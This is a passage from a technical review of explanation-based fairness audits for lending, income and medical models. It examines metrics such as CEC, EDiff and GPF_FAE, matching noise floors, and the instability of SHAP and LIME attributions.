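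In a follow-up, *Procedural Fairness and Its Relationship with Distributive Fairness in Machine Learning* (2025), Wang, Huang and colleagues controlled the bias in the data instead. They gave 20,000 people random labels, half favourable and half not, and drew two ordinary features that depend on the label. They then placed a chosen percentage of the people with favourable labels in the advantaged group, along with 100 minus that percentage of the rest. At 50 per cent, group and label are unrelated. At 65 per cent, the advantaged group contains 65 per cent of the people with favourable labels and only 35 per cent of the others.

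With the 65 per cent data, an ordinary network scored 0.049 and gave favourable predictions to the advantaged group 33.6 percentage points more often. A network trained with a penalty on differences between its explanations for matched people scored a perfect 1.000 but still had a gap of 22.2 points. With the 50 per cent data, a network trained the same way also scored 1.0, and its gap was 1.2 points.

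The design can be used to check whether the perfect score with the 65 per cent data was correct. If the network ignored group and proxy entirely, its accuracy of 87.2 per cent would mean that its rate of favourable predictions was about 74 points higher among people with favourable labels than among the rest. Favourable labels are 30 points more common in the advantaged group, so the expected gap between groups is 30 per cent of 74, or 22 points, almost exactly the observed gap. The network probably treated everyone alike, and the remaining gap came from the data. Whether that makes its decisions fair depends on where the labels came from, which the score does not measure.

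### The German Credit failure

The only poor result among the fair networks was 0.525, for the German borrowers. It rose to 0.708 when Wang and colleagues searched for partners among all 1,000 people instead of 200.

They blamed poor matches, and confirmed this on the Dutch census, which has plenty of possible partners. They took a fair network that scored 1.0 and restricted the search to smaller and smaller pools of people. The partners became less similar and the score fell. The score levelled off only when the pool had about 1,200 people, and that number would probably differ for data with more features. Only the quality of the matches changed, so a low score from a small dataset could easily be a false alarm.

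As a test with a cut-off of 0.05, the score gave the right answer on average for the German data, and 0.525 is close to the average p-value for two random samples from the same distribution. The result is a failure only if the score measures the degree of fairness, so that a network scoring 0.525 is about half as fair as one scoring 1.0. Wang and colleagues do treat the score this way, so the result is a problem for their interpretation. The score also varied a lot between runs in the logistic regression sweep on these data, where it averaged less than 0.60 even with no weight on sex.

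To remedy this, they generated artificial partners from a smoothed version of the other group. In the sweep on the German data, these partners gave more accurate assessments than real ones did. However, the planted bias was a flat bonus for one sex, so the sweep cannot show whether the test would miss bias that works through a proxy when the generated partners are near copies of the applicant.

### A high score with no planted bias

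Popoola and Sheppard generated data for 10,000 people, with 20 features each, to test CEC, their score for the angle between two explanations. Ten are financial features unrelated to the protected attribute. Five are proxies, whose averages differ between the groups by half a standard deviation, and five are noise. The label depends only on a weighted sum of the financial features, plus a random error.

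| Training method | CEC score | Share in the "hidden bias" regime |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.293 | 38.9% |
| Adversarial debiasing | 0.292 | 39.1% |
| Threshold adjustment | 0.601 | 98.5% |
| Trained against the CEC score | 0.275 | 30.0% |

They describe these data as having procedural bias "embedded synthetically", and say the improvement is small, from 0.293 to 0.275, because the bias lies in the controlled environment and not in the trained models. It is unclear what bias they mean, since the labels follow one formula for both groups and that formula ignores the proxies. Using the proxies therefore doesn't improve a network's predictions, and if the protected attribute is not among its inputs, the network cannot apply separate formulas to the two groups.

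A more plausible reading is that most of the 0.293 is a noise floor from imperfect matches, and its size can be estimated for this design. In each round of their fivefold cross-validation, the training data have 8,000 people, of whom about 4,000 belong to the other group if the groups are equal. If the financial features are independent and normally distributed, a person's nearest partner on all ten will typically be about 1.6 standard deviations away, since 4,000 people leave wide gaps in ten dimensions. A typical person is about 3.2 standard deviations from the average. For a group-blind linear model, the score is then roughly

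$$\frac{1.6}{3.2 + 3.2} = 0.25.$$

This leaves only about 0.04 for everything else, including any small weights the network put on the ten unmatched features. Training against the score may have reduced those weights. The network's AUC also rose slightly, from 0.992 to 0.996, as expected if it had stopped using irrelevant inputs. On this reading, most of the 38.9 per cent of people in the "hidden bias" regime are false alarms.

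The result for threshold adjustment is also strange. This method changes the approval cut-offs after training without changing the network, so the network's attributions, and its score of 0.293, should not have changed. The method is meant to equalise error rates, but the gap between them grew from 0.049 to 0.596. Popoola and Sheppard conclude that forcing predictions to agree can make reasoning less consistent, but an implementation problem seems at least as likely.

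They could have measured the noise floor directly with the method described in *Biased Models Have Biased Explanations* (2020), which is to randomise the protected attribute, keep the group proportions the same, and recalculate the difference between explanations. If random groups also gave a CEC score of about 0.29, actual group membership would explain none of it. *Feature Importance Disparities for Data Bias Investigations* (2023) reports a similar test on 4,000 artificial people whose outcomes were unrelated to age, sex or race. The average difference in feature importance was still above zero, because random differences do not cancel when a measure uses their absolute values.

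### Proxies and features the model ignores

Mougan and colleagues built one case with bias and one without to test their Equal Treatment inspector, which tries to predict people's group from the model's explanations. They simulated 10,000 people with three features, $X_1$, $X_2$ and $X_3$. A person's group depends on whether a fourth, hidden variable is positive, and they varied the correlation between that variable and $X_3$ from 0 to 1. In the "indirect" case, the target depends on $X_1 + X_2 + X_3$, so using the proxy, $X_3$, improves the model's predictions. In the "uninformative" case, the target depends only on $X_1 + X_2$.

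For comparison, they trained other inspectors to predict the group from the raw inputs, the model's predictions, or both. In the uninformative case, the inspectors with access to the inputs gave a false alarm that grew with the correlation, because $X_3$ reveals the group even though the model doesn't need it. The explanation-based inspector correctly stayed at an AUC of about 0.5. This is an advantage over checking only whether the groups' data differ.

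In the indirect case, the AUC rose with the correlation for both explanations and predictions, but more slowly for predictions, because they mix $X_3$ with two equally large contributions that carry no information about group. With a perfect correlation, the attribution to $X_3$ reveals everyone's group, so the AUC for explanations can reach 1, while even the best possible inspector would reach only about 0.77 using predictions. Explanations therefore made the proxy easier to detect, but comparing predictions would have detected it too.

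Explanations were more useful for finding the source of the bias. One version of the experiment had two proxies, one half as strongly correlated with the group as the other. The inspector's coefficients for both proxies grew with the correlation, faster for the stronger one, while those for the two features that weren't proxies were zero. When neither proxy was useful for the model's predictions, all the coefficients were zero.

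Replacing SHAP with LIME gave similar results in both the indirect and the uninformative case, though SHAP was more stable and much faster. This comparison is better evidence of robustness than the logistic regression sweep because the model used boosted decision trees rather than a linear formula. But the model had only three inputs, and Mougan and colleagues warn that LIME's linear approximations may work poorly with many more.

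When they also assigned people in a real census dataset to groups at random, the inspector's AUC was 0.501, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.494 to 0.507. So its noise floor, unlike that of CEC, is almost exactly at its theoretical value. But a high AUC does not mean that the model uses separate formulas for different groups. In the indirect case, one formula for everybody was enough to fit the target.

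### The bias that these experiments leave out

Ferrara describes a model that favours a group on one feature and penalises it on another, so that the two biases cancel out. Comparing explanations is meant to catch this kind of bias, but Wang, Popoola, Mougan and their colleagues did not deliberately plant it in any of their experiments. They planted a direct effect of group membership, a proxy with the same weight for everyone, or nothing. A second test in *Feature Importance Disparities for Data Bias Investigations* comes closest. The researchers altered a subgroup's outcomes so that one feature had an unusual importance in that subgroup, and the search algorithm found that feature. But because they changed the outcomes, the test does not show that explanations can find bias that outcomes don't reveal.

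In a simple experiment, researchers could generate labels for men from 2 × income + credit history and for women from income + 2 × credit history, keeping the distribution of each feature the same in both groups. They could then train networks on such labels, varying how far apart the two formulas are, and compare their scores with those of a network trained on a single formula.

Some of the measures might not detect this bias well. If both features average zero in both groups, only the spread of the attributions differs between men and women, and the logistic regression that Mougan and colleagues use as their inspector would miss that difference. The bank with these two formulas scored 0.160 on CEC in the earlier example, where the man and woman had identical finances. That is less than the 0.25 that imperfect matching alone would produce in Popoola and Sheppard's generated data. If the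 two effects combined like independent errors, the bias would raise the score from 0.25 to about 0.30, and an auditor who had not measured the noise floor could not detect the increase.

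## Studies of trained models on lending, income and medical data

In real records, the true bias is unknown, so researchers can't check a score against it. They can still measure how far explanations diverge in ordinary models, whether training can reduce the divergence, and what then happens to accuracy and outcomes. Most researchers add a term to the training objective that penalizes a network for differences between explanations as well as for wrong predictions.

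### Credit, income and mortgage records

Popoola and Sheppard tested CEC on three sets of real records. They compared men with women in the German credit and Adult income data, and white with non-white applicants in the 2024 mortgage data that American lenders report under the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act. They matched the mortgage applicants on income, loan amount, loan term, property value, debt-to-income ratio and loan-to-value ratio.

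On each dataset they compared an ordinary neural network with five established methods for equalising error rates between groups:

- Data repair edits the features before training so that they reveal less about group membership.
- Threshold adjustment changes the approval cut-offs for each group after training.
- The reductions method trains a series of classifiers on reweighted data and mixes their decisions at random.
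- Lagrangian training adjusts a penalty on the error-rate gap as training proceeds.
- Adversarial debiasing sets a second network to guess people's group from the first network's output, and trains the first to make this hard.

They also trained their own network with two penalties, one on the error-rate gap and one on the CEC score. The error-rate gap in the table is the larger of two differences between the groups' approval rates, one among people with a good outcome and the other among people with a bad outcome. The results are averages from fivefold cross-validation.

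| Training method | German: CEC | German: "hidden bias" | German: error gap | Adult: CEC | Adult: error gap | Mortgages: CEC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.559 | 67.9% | 0.210 | 0.478 | 0.124 | 0.360 |
| Data repair | 0.536 | 90.7% | 0.339 | 0.582 | 0.297 | 0.389 |
| Threshold adjustment | 0.547 | 91.6% | 0.182 | 0.602 | 0.351 | 0.398 |
| Reductions | 0.544 | 89.9% | 0.212 | 0.600 | 0.048 | 0.394 |
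| Lagrangian | 0.561 | 68.0% | 0.252 | 0.479 | 0.140 | 0.362 |
| Adversarial | 0.556 | 71.4% | 0.135 | 0.485 | 0.158 | 0.359 |
| Trained on CEC | 0.208 | 17.1% | 0.018 | 0.083 | 0.062 | 0.159 |

Training against the score lowers it. On the German data, the score fell from 0.559 to 0.208, equivalent to narrowing the angle between two explanations from 68 to 24 degrees. The network also became somewhat worse at ranking people, with the AUC falling from 0.735 to 0.693 on the German data and from 0.907 to 0.876 on Adult.

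It is harder to say what the high starting scores mean. Popoola and Sheppard attribute the German score to lending practices of the 1990s that treated men and women differently, and the lower mortgage score to modern regulation. But imperfect matching could explain the German score without any discrimination. They matched borrowers on seven of the 20 features. Suppose a group-blind linear model weights all 20 equally, the features are independent, and partners agree perfectly on those seven but only by chance on the other 13. The cosine of the angle between their explanations is then about 7/20, or 0.35, and the score is

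$$\frac{1}{2}\sqrt{2(1 - 0.35)} \approx 0.57.$$

The ordinary network scored 0.559. For Adult, with four of 14 features matched, the same calculation gives 0.60, which is above the ordinary network's 0.478. These estimates are rough because real networks do not weight features equally, but they are high enough that neither 0.559 nor 0.478 is good evidence of discrimination.

This also suggests that training could reduce the score by making the network depend on fewer features, mostly the matched ones. If a network used income alone, each explanation would have a single non-zero entry, and any two people on the same side of the baseline would score 0. The score would be the same whether the network had stopped using marital status, which may be an improvement, or a relevant qualification that the auditor left out of the matching, which would not be.

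The mortgage results have further problems. The CEC-trained network's score is 0.159 in the results table but 0.26 in the text. The table also lists that network's average AUC as 0.995 with a standard deviation of 0.078, which is impossible for five values that cannot exceed 1. The ordinary network's AUC of 0.998 is also suspiciously high. Public mortgage files contain fields such as the interest rate and the reasons for refusal, which lenders fill in only after deciding. If the inputs included such fields, the network was mostly recovering the lenders' decisions, and its explanations would be little help in understanding how a model assesses applicants.

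### The claim that 90 per cent of applicants face hidden bias

Popoola and Sheppard claim that outcome-fair methods leave about 90 per cent of applicants in the German data in the "hidden bias" regime, where a counterfactual pair gets the same prediction for different reasons. The figure comes from data repair, threshold adjustment and reductions, but these methods did not make outcomes fair on the German data. The error gap was 0.339 with data repair, 0.182 with threshold adjustment and 0.212 with reductions, compared with 0.210 for the ordinary network.

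The ordinary network's explanations were no less consistent either. With this network, 68 per cent of applicants were in the hidden-bias regime, and roughly another 24 per cent were in the regime where both the prediction and the reasoning differ. The reasoning therefore differed for about 92 per cent, much the same as for the other three methods, and the average CEC score was slightly higher. More pairs received the same prediction, which moved them into the hidden-bias regime. Popoola and Sheppard describe this shift, but treat it as a worsening because outcome tests can no longer detect the problem. There is no published cut-off for "different reasoning", so nobody can say how large the differences were.

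On Adult, as on the generated data, threshold adjustment raised the CEC score although it does not change the network. The score rose from 0.478 to 0.602, far more than it varied between folds. It is unclear how Popoola and Sheppard computed the attributions. They may have tried to explain the final yes-or-no decisions, and the fall in AUC from 0.907 to 0.771 suggests that they used those decisions for at least part of the evaluation. But integrated gradients cannot explain a yes-or-no decision directly, because its gradient is zero everywhere except at the cut-off, where it is undefined.

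They may instead have explained a substitute model trained to imitate the decisions. This could also be why data repair, threshold adjustment and reductions all scored between 0.58 and 0.61 on Adult, even though they work in quite different ways. Two unrelated explanations score about 0.71, so a poor substitute could push scores toward that value. They do not report which procedure they used, so the comparison with these methods is not reliable.

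The comparison with Lagrangian and adversarial training is more reliable because both produce ordinary networks with usable gradients. Neither method changed the CEC score much on any of the three datasets. Adversarial training did reduce the error gap on the German dataset from 0.210 to 0.135, which is modest evidence that a method can improve outcomes without making explanations more similar.

### An error gap of exactly zero

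Popoola and Sheppard also claim that consistent explanations bring fair outcomes with them. To support this, they trained four versions of the network on the German data with different combinations of penalties:

| Penalties | F1 | Error gap | CEC | "Hidden bias" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8205 | 0.2615 | 0.5784 | 70.5% |
| Error gap | 0.8401 | 0.3460 | 0.5700 | 71.4% |
| CEC | 0.8235 | 0.0000 | 0.2329 | 21.0% |
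| Both | 0.8352 | 0.0696 | 0.2360 | 23.3% |

The third row appears to show that penalising inconsistent explanations removed the error gap completely, with no loss in F1. F1 combines precision, the share of approvals that were correct, with recall, the share of good borrowers that the model approved:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}.$$

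In the German data, 70 per cent of borrowers are good risks. A bank that approved everybody would have a precision of 0.7 and a recall of 1, so its F1 would be 1.4/1.7, or 0.8235. Its error gap would be zero, because it would approve every man and every woman. The network's F1 and error gap in the table match these values, so it had very probably learned to approve everyone.

Two other results fit this explanation. If everyone is approved, both members of every pair get the same prediction, so no pair can be in either regime where predictions differ. Popoola and Sheppard report that such pairs appeared when they added the penalty on the error gap. When they varied the strength of the penalties, F1 stayed above 0.82 and the error gap stayed near zero over a wide range of moderate settings. They present this as a sign of robustness, but approving nearly everyone would produce the same pattern.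 They mention near-constant predictions only at higher settings.

The main German result may have a milder form of the problem. The network trained on CEC approved men and women at rates within one percentage point of each other, and its F1 of 0.815 was slightly below what approving everyone would achieve. Its AUC of 0.693 shows that it ranked borrowers better than chance, but the ranking has little effect on who gets a loan if nearly every score is above the cut-off. Reporting the approval rate would show whether the network approved nearly everyone.

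The second row of the table is also odd, because penalizing the error gap made it larger. The authors also say this penalty made hidden bias worse, from 70.5 to 71.4 per cent. All four percentages correspond to whole numbers of people out of 210, so the test probably had 210 people, in which case the increase was two people.

On Adult, the CEC-trained network reached an F1 of 0.656, and its error gap was half that of the ordinary network. Predicting a high income for everyone cannot explain these results, because only about a quarter of the people in the dataset have one, so the F1 would be about 0.4. This is better evidence that reducing the CEC score can go with fairer outcomes, but the network's training also included a penalty on the error gap, which may have caused the improvement.

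### Training against GCIG and EDiff

In March 2026, Popoola and Sheppard published similar tests of GCIG, which explains the model's prediction for each person against the averages of two groups. They compared their network, FairX, which had penalties on both GCIG and the error gap, with the same six methods on Adult, the German data, COMPAS and a Portuguese bank's marketing records.

| Data | GCIG: ordinary | GCIG: FairX | Error gap: ordinary | Error gap: FairX |
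|---|---|---|---|---|
| German borrowers | 0.190 | 0.066 | 0.333 | 0.120 |
| COMPAS | 0.193 | 0.034 | 0.023 | 0.023 |
| Adult | 0.191 | 0.054 | 0.142 | 0.141 |
| Bank marketing | 0.169 | 0.057 | 0.076 | 0.062 |

F1 barely changed on any dataset. GCIG fell by about two-thirds or more on all four, but the error gap fell substantially only on the German data. GCIG mostly measures reliance on features whose averages differ between the groups, so the network probably reduced its use of those features, and this made little difference to errors on the other three datasets.

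The COMPAS figures may not be reliable. The ordinary network's F1 of 0.967 is surprisingly high, because reoffending is hard to predict from these records. The networks that Wang and colleagues trained on COMPAS were right only 68 per cent of the time. The inputs may have included a column that reveals the answer. The GCIG of the network without penalties is also inconsistent. It is 0.193 in the main results but 0.030 in a separate experiment on the same data, which was meant to show that both penalties are necessary. This unexplained discrepancy is much larger than the differences the authors interpret in that experiment, such as a rise from 0.030 to 0.034.

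Germino and colleagues ran a broader comparison for EDiff, which adds up the changes in attributions after an exact flip. They used nine datasets, including lending, census, education and medical records, and repeated everything on ten random splits of the data. They compared an ordinary network and five fairness methods with three networks of their own. One of these had only the EDiff penalty as its objective. The other two combined it with F1 and equal approval rates, and differed only in how many people's explanations they computed during training. The results are average ranks among the nine models, where 1 is best:

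| Model | AUC | Equal approval rates | EDiff | $\mathrm{GPF}_{\mathrm{FAE}}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2.7 | 6.6 | 6.1 | 4.7 |
| Reductions | 6.7 | 3.9 | 7.0 | 4.6 |
| Threshold adjustment | 6.8 | 3.7 | 5.1 | 5.4 |
| Adversarial | 6.9 | 6.4 | 7.5 | 6.8 |
| EDiff only | 7.9 | 3.7 | 2.5 | 6.5 |
| All three objectives | 4.7 | 3.9 | 3.2 | 4.0 |

The network trained only on EDiff did well on equal approval rates but had the worst average rank for prediction. This is similar to the German result with an error gap of zero, since when a network gives everybody nearly the same score, there is little to explain and there are few ways to treat groups differently. Germino and colleagues also trained a network only for equal approval rates. They note that it had no predictive value, yet its average rank on EDiff was better than that of the network trained only on EDiff (2.2 against 3.8 among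 eight versions). A low EDiff therefore means little unless the model also predicts well.

The last column shows that two measures of procedural fairness can give conflicting results. The network trained only on EDiff was the second-worst of the nine on $\mathrm{GPF}_{\mathrm{FAE}}$, the p-value that Wang and colleagues use. This is probably because EDiff shrinks when all the outputs are close together, while a tiny but consistent difference between men and women can still produce a low p-value.

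The network with all three objectives was more balanced, with average predictive performance and good ranks on both kinds of fairness. Germino and colleagues also asked how often each method would be the best choice if users weighted F1, equal approval rates and EDiff differently. Their network was best for 59 per cent of possible weightings, and data repair came second with 17 per cent. The test favoured their network because it had been trained on exactly those three criteria and its competitors had not.

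The two bar-exam models that illustrate a bad and a good EDiff are a clearer case of equal outcomes with unequal explanations. Both predicted success at almost equal rates for men and women, with gaps of 0.0003 for the model with the bad EDiff and 0.0027 for the other. In the model with the bad EDiff, which used adversarial debiasing, the attribution to sex counted against men and offset higher contributions from their other features.

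### Contributions that cancel out

Özbulak, Jimenez-del-Toro and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation-Aware Fairness Beyond Output Parity*, studied this kind of cancellation in medical images. Their networks turn an image into a list of numbers, multiply each by a weight and add up the results to get a score for disease. Each product is that number's contribution. Among patients with the same diagnosis, let $\Delta_k$ be the difference between a group's average contribution from number $k$ and the average for everyone. The difference in average scores is then the sum of these gaps, and positive gaps can cancel negative ones. They measure how much cancels with the ratio

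$$C = 1 - \frac{\left| \sum_k \Delta_k \right|}{\sum_k \left| \Delta_k \right|}.$$

If one gap is +3 and another is −2, the scores differ by 1 and the sizes of the gaps add up to 5, so $C$ is 0.8. $C$ is 0 when no gaps cancel.

Researchers trained 960 models either to recognise malignant skin lesions, with patients grouped as men or women, or to detect glaucoma in eye scans, with patients grouped as Asian, black or white. They started with three existing penalties for unequal scores or errors, then added to each a penalty on the total size of the contribution gaps. For every combination, they picked the fairest model whose accuracy was close to that of the best ordinary model.

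Adding the second penalty improved the results in all six comparisons. The error gap fell from 5.5–6.0 percentage points to 3.7–4.2 on skin lesions, and from 7.2–8.3 points to 6.1–7.2 on glaucoma. Balanced accuracy, the average accuracy on healthy and diseased cases, changed by at most 0.4 points. The cancellation ratio fell from 0.63–0.83 to 0.29–0.46. So with the existing penalties alone, most of the difference in contributions cancelled out before it reached the score.

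However, the comparison favoured the combined penalties. Özbulak and colleagues tried five strengths for each existing penalty but 25 combinations when they added the second penalty, and they picked the fairest model using the test data. The best of 25 attempts will usually look better than the best of five, even if the extra penalty does nothing. Their other measure, which summarises the whole trade-off between accuracy and fairness, improved by 1.5 to 10.6 per cent, but it has the same problem. The confidence intervals don't correct for this, since they are also based on comparing 25 settings with five. Trying 25 strengths of each existing penalty would have been a fairer test.

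The cancellation ratio for an image network also depends on an arbitrary choice of axes. The numbers inside the network have no fixed meaning, and one can rotate their axes without changing any prediction. Suppose two numbers both have a weight of 1, and the average for one group is 1 higher on the first and 1 lower on the second. The contribution gaps are then +1 and −1, which cancel. After a rotation of 45 degrees, one of the new numbers has all the weight but does not differ between the groups, and the other differs but has a weight of zero. Both gaps are now zero, although every patient gets the same score as before. This objection is much weaker for a lending model, because income and debt are separate facts about a person.

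### Taking sex out of the model

Papanikou, Pla Karidi and colleagues (2025), in *Explanations as Bias Detectors*, trained random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees, to predict high incomes from Adult and from 2023 census data for California and Louisiana. They then tried the simplest remedy for unequal treatment, removing the protected attribute, by retraining the models without sex as an input. In the table, the gap is the difference between men and women in the share predicted to have a high income. The last two columns give the average difference between men's and women's attributions to sex in the original model, among people with a high predicted income.

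| Data | Gap with sex | Gap without sex | SHAP difference | LIME difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.165 | 0.152 | 0.014 | 0.132 |
| California | 0.108 | 0.064 | 0.076 | 0.116 |
| Louisiana | 0.256 | 0.129 | 0.194 | 0.216 |

Removing sex from Adult left 92 per cent of the gap. SHAP attributions moved from sex to marital status and to a field called "relationship", which records whether someone is a husband or a wife and so often reveals their sex. Removing sex had a bigger effect in California and Louisiana, where the gap fell by about 40 and 50 per cent respectively. In those data, sex correlated mainly with occupation, so the models probably had fewer substitutes for it. Accuracy fell by one to three percentage points. The results for race were similar. Removing race from Adult barely changed the gap between black and white people, which went from 0.099 to 0.102, but in Louisiana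 the gap fell from 0.261 to 0.155.

An exact flip would find no divergence in the retrained Adult model, despite a gap of 15 percentage points. The shift in attributions shows which features took over from sex, which helps an auditor find proxies. It does not show how much of the remaining gap is unfair, because some of that gap may come from real differences in hours or occupation.

SHAP and LIME ranked the datasets differently by how much sex mattered. SHAP's ranking matched the effect of removing sex from the model, which was smallest for Adult and largest for Louisiana. LIME gave sex a larger role in Adult than in California, although removing it had a smaller effect in Adult. Three datasets are too few to establish a rule, and Papanikou and colleagues explained predictions for only 50 or 100 people from each group, but LIME alone would have been misleading about how much removing sex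 from the Adult model could achieve.

### Whether fair reasoning and fair outcomes go together

Papanikou and colleagues conclude that unequal outcomes tend to come with signs of an unfair process, such as attributions to sex that favour men. But all their models had significantly unequal outcomes, so they could not check whether these signs disappear when outcomes are equal. Popoola and Sheppard's work on GCIG covered a range of outcomes. Across 140 trained models, the correlation between GCIG and the error gap was 0.24, so one accounted for about 6 per cent of the variation in the other. The correlation was 0.38 on the German data, 0.26 on bank marketing, and close to zero or slightly negative on Adult and COMPAS. This supports their view that the two scores measure different things, though noise in either score would also weaken the correlation.

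Wang and colleagues trained an ordinary network on COMPAS records that included race. The rates at which it labelled black defendants and other defendants as likely to reoffend differed by 23.9 percentage points, compared with a gap of 13.2 points in recorded reoffending. Yet the average $\mathrm{GPF}_{\mathrm{FAE}}$ score was 0.619, well above the 0.05 cut-off, and the attributions to race did not clearly favour either group. The network seems to have treated similar defendants similarly, with most of the gap coming from differences between the groups in the rest of their records.

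A pass on this test is weak evidence by itself. The group-blind COMPAS network, which was built to be fair, still had a gap of 18.2 points. Such gaps can exceed those in the data because the network gives each person the more likely label. If 55 per cent of one group and 45 per cent of another reoffend, and the network's inputs contain nothing else that predicts reoffending, it will label everyone in the first group as a reoffender and nobody in the second.

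In their 2025 follow-up, Wang and colleagues measured what happens to outcomes when training makes explanations more consistent. The penalty that they had tried on generated data gave these results on real data:

| Data | $\mathrm{GPF}_{\mathrm{FAE}}$ before | After | Outcome gap before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.013 | 0.747 | 0.180 | 0.154 |
| Bank marketing (resampled) | 0.002 | 0.993 | 0.150 | 0.069 |
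| Credit card default (resampled) | 0.000 | 0.938 | 0.126 | 0.058 |
| KDD census (resampled) | 0.000 | 0.952 | 0.104 | 0.026 |
| Law students | 0.422 | 0.808 | 0.201 | 0.063 |
| COMPAS | 0.619 | 0.982 | 0.239 | 0.261 |

With their generated data included, the average gap fell from 0.191 to 0.122, and accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. Some of the cases were easy, which weakens the support this result seems to give to the idea that consistent reasoning improves outcomes. The researchers had again widened the gap themselves in the three resampled datasets. The other features cannot fully explain a gap made this way, so a network can fit the data better by using group membership directly, which the penalty discourages.

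The law-student result may arise partly because the network makes nearly the same prediction for every student. About 89 per cent of these students passed the bar exam, so predicting a pass for everyone would be 89.0 per cent accurate and leave no gap. The network trained for consistency was 89.5 per cent accurate, compared with 89.9 per cent for the ordinary one. With a stronger penalty, the gap fell to 0.004.

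On COMPAS the outcome gap widened slightly. The ordinary network did not clearly favour either group, so there was little unequal treatment to remove, and the difference in people's records remained. This contradicts Popoola and Sheppard's suggestion that fair outcomes follow from consistent reasoning. It fits better with Wang and colleagues' own account that outcome gaps come from both the data and the model's treatment of similar people. Training for consistency changes only how the model treats similar people.

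The studies agree more that equalising outcomes often fails to make a model's explanations fair. When Wang and colleagues trained networks to equalise outcomes, using three different methods, the gaps in outcomes shrank but most $\mathrm{GPF}_{\mathrm{FAE}}$ scores stayed near zero, which indicates an unfair process. On COMPAS and the law-student data, where the ordinary networks had passed the test, the process became unfair, with attributions to the protected attribute now favouring the disadvantaged group. Germino and colleagues similarly found that the reductions method ranked well on equal approval rates but below the ordinary network on EDiff.

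Wang and colleagues show how this happens by extending their logistic regression sweep to negative weights on group membership. At a weight of zero, the outcome gap comes from the data. As they moved the weight in favour of the disadvantaged group, the gap shrank almost to zero and then grew in the other direction. The $\mathrm{GPF}_{\mathrm{FAE}}$ score fell throughout. For data like these, a lender that wants equal approval rates has to treat similar applicants differently, unless it changes which features the model uses.

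## How unstable attributions are and how much of a score is noise

The two people in a matched pair never have identical records, so comparing their explanations also tests how an attribution method responds to small changes in input. If the method responds strongly to any small change, two men with similar finances will get different explanations, just as a man and a woman would. An auditor who looks only at mixed pairs cannot distinguish this instability from bias. The algebra showed that imperfect matching can give even a group-blind model a high CEC score, and random sampling, data coding and retraining add further noise.

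### Change in explanation per change in input

Local stability compares how far an explanation moves with how far the input moved:

$$L(x, x') = \frac{\lVert \phi(x) - \phi(x') \rVert}{\lVert x - x' \rVert}.$$

An explanation is locally stable at $x$ if this ratio is small for every $x'$ nearby. For the lender that scores everyone by 2 × income + credit history, with attributions measured from a fixed baseline, raising income by 0.1 raises income's attribution by 0.2, so the ratio is 2. Changing only credit history gives a ratio of 1, and no combination of changes gives more than 2. Two applicants half a unit apart can therefore have attributions up to one point apart without any bias.

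A high ratio can come from the model rather than from a fault in the attribution method. Suppose a lender's model adds a point for anyone who earns at least 30,000. Applicants earning 29,900 and 30,100 will have income attributions a full point apart, and both explanations are accurate because the model jumps at 30,000. Decision trees consist entirely of such jumps. The explanations for a matched pair on either side of one will differ even if both people belong to the same group.

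Patel (2026) reports in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* that Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola argued in 2018 that similar inputs should get similar explanations, proposed ways to measure this, and found that common methods did poorly. Caraker and colleagues report that Ghorbani and a co-author showed in 2019 that small changes to a neural network's input can disrupt its attributions.

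More recently, Käsbohrer, Mair and Jiang (2026), in *Assessing Explanation Fragility of SHAP using Counterfactuals*, tested SHAP on four fairness datasets with the kind of data lenders use. Their models were a logistic regression, a neural network and several kinds of decision tree. They altered each person's record with DiCE, which *ExplainBench* (2025) describes as making minimal changes that lead to a different outcome. These counterfactuals change the decision, not the person's sex or race. Käsbohrer and colleagues ran DiCE with several random seeds, removed duplicates and kept the copies closest to the original. They then computed attributions for the original and the copies against the same background data, and recorded how far each attribution moved. They report that small, realistic changes can shift feature importance a great deal.

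Some of that movement is unavoidable, because every altered copy gets a different decision. If an applicant's log-odds rise from −1 to 0.1, the attributions must rise by 1.1 in total to satisfy completeness. For the logistic regression, each attribution moves by the feature's weight times the change in the feature, so a large shift in that model is not evidence against SHAP. People far from the decision boundary need bigger changes to cross it. If more women than men are far from the boundary, women's explanations will move further even if the ratio $L$ is the same for both. Käsbohrer and colleagues report distance to the boundary next to their stability results, which helps an auditor check for this.

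### Running the same method twice

LIME and the usual versions of SHAP rely on random samples, so their attributions can change between runs even when the model and the person being explained stay the same. Patel measured this on a random forest trained on the Adult data, explaining the same 120 people several times. A rerun typically moved the attribution to age by 0.09 per cent of the total size of a person's attributions with Kernel SHAP, and by 0.44 per cent with LIME. Even if the attributions to all 12 features moved by that amount, the changes would add up to only about 1 per cent for SHAP and 5 per cent for LIME, which would hardly affect a CEC score of 0.3. These figures depend on the number of samples, which was 1,500 feature subsets for SHAP and 5,000 altered copies for LIME.

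Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, found more serious changes when they also redrew the background data, the records SHAP uses to fill in missing features. In one example, a neural network rejected an applicant in the German credit data with high confidence. The model, applicant and prediction stayed the same between runs, but the three most important features were credit amount, existing credit lines and loan duration in one run, and savings, checking account status and credit history in another.

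They ran Kernel SHAP five times for each person, with 100 background records each time, and compared every two runs. They counted how often the two top-three lists disagreed by more than a benchmark based on randomly perturbed rankings. The rates were highest for a type of neural network called FT-Transformer:

| Data | Comparisons above the benchmark |
|---|---|
| American census income | 24% |
| German borrowers | 28% |
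| Diabetes | 30% |
| Give Me Some Credit (loans) | 49% |

In the last dataset, even the most important feature differed in 43 per cent of comparisons. Some explanations were unstable even when the model's confidence in its prediction was high.

When Hwang and colleagues measured the distance between the full lists of attributions instead, almost no comparison exceeded the benchmark for that measure. Both results can be true because a tiny change in the attributions can reorder features whose attributions are nearly equal. The distance benchmark is also quite lenient, and they warn that passing it does not make an explanation robust. Still, the results suggest that a statement such as "income was the main reason for him and debt for her" is less stable than a CEC or EDiff score, which uses the sizes of all the attributions.

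A common way to make SHAP more repeatable is to summarise the background data with a few cluster averages. In the Give Me Some Credit data, this greatly reduced the differences between runs, but the explanations were roughly three to eight times as far from those calculated with the full training data as explanations based on random samples were. For a decision tree, the top-three list differed from the full-data list by more than the benchmark in 89 per cent of comparisons, against 6 per cent with random samples. Explaining a prediction relative to cluster averages is a different question from explaining it relative to the full data, so agreement between runs is not evidence that an explanation is the one the auditor wanted.

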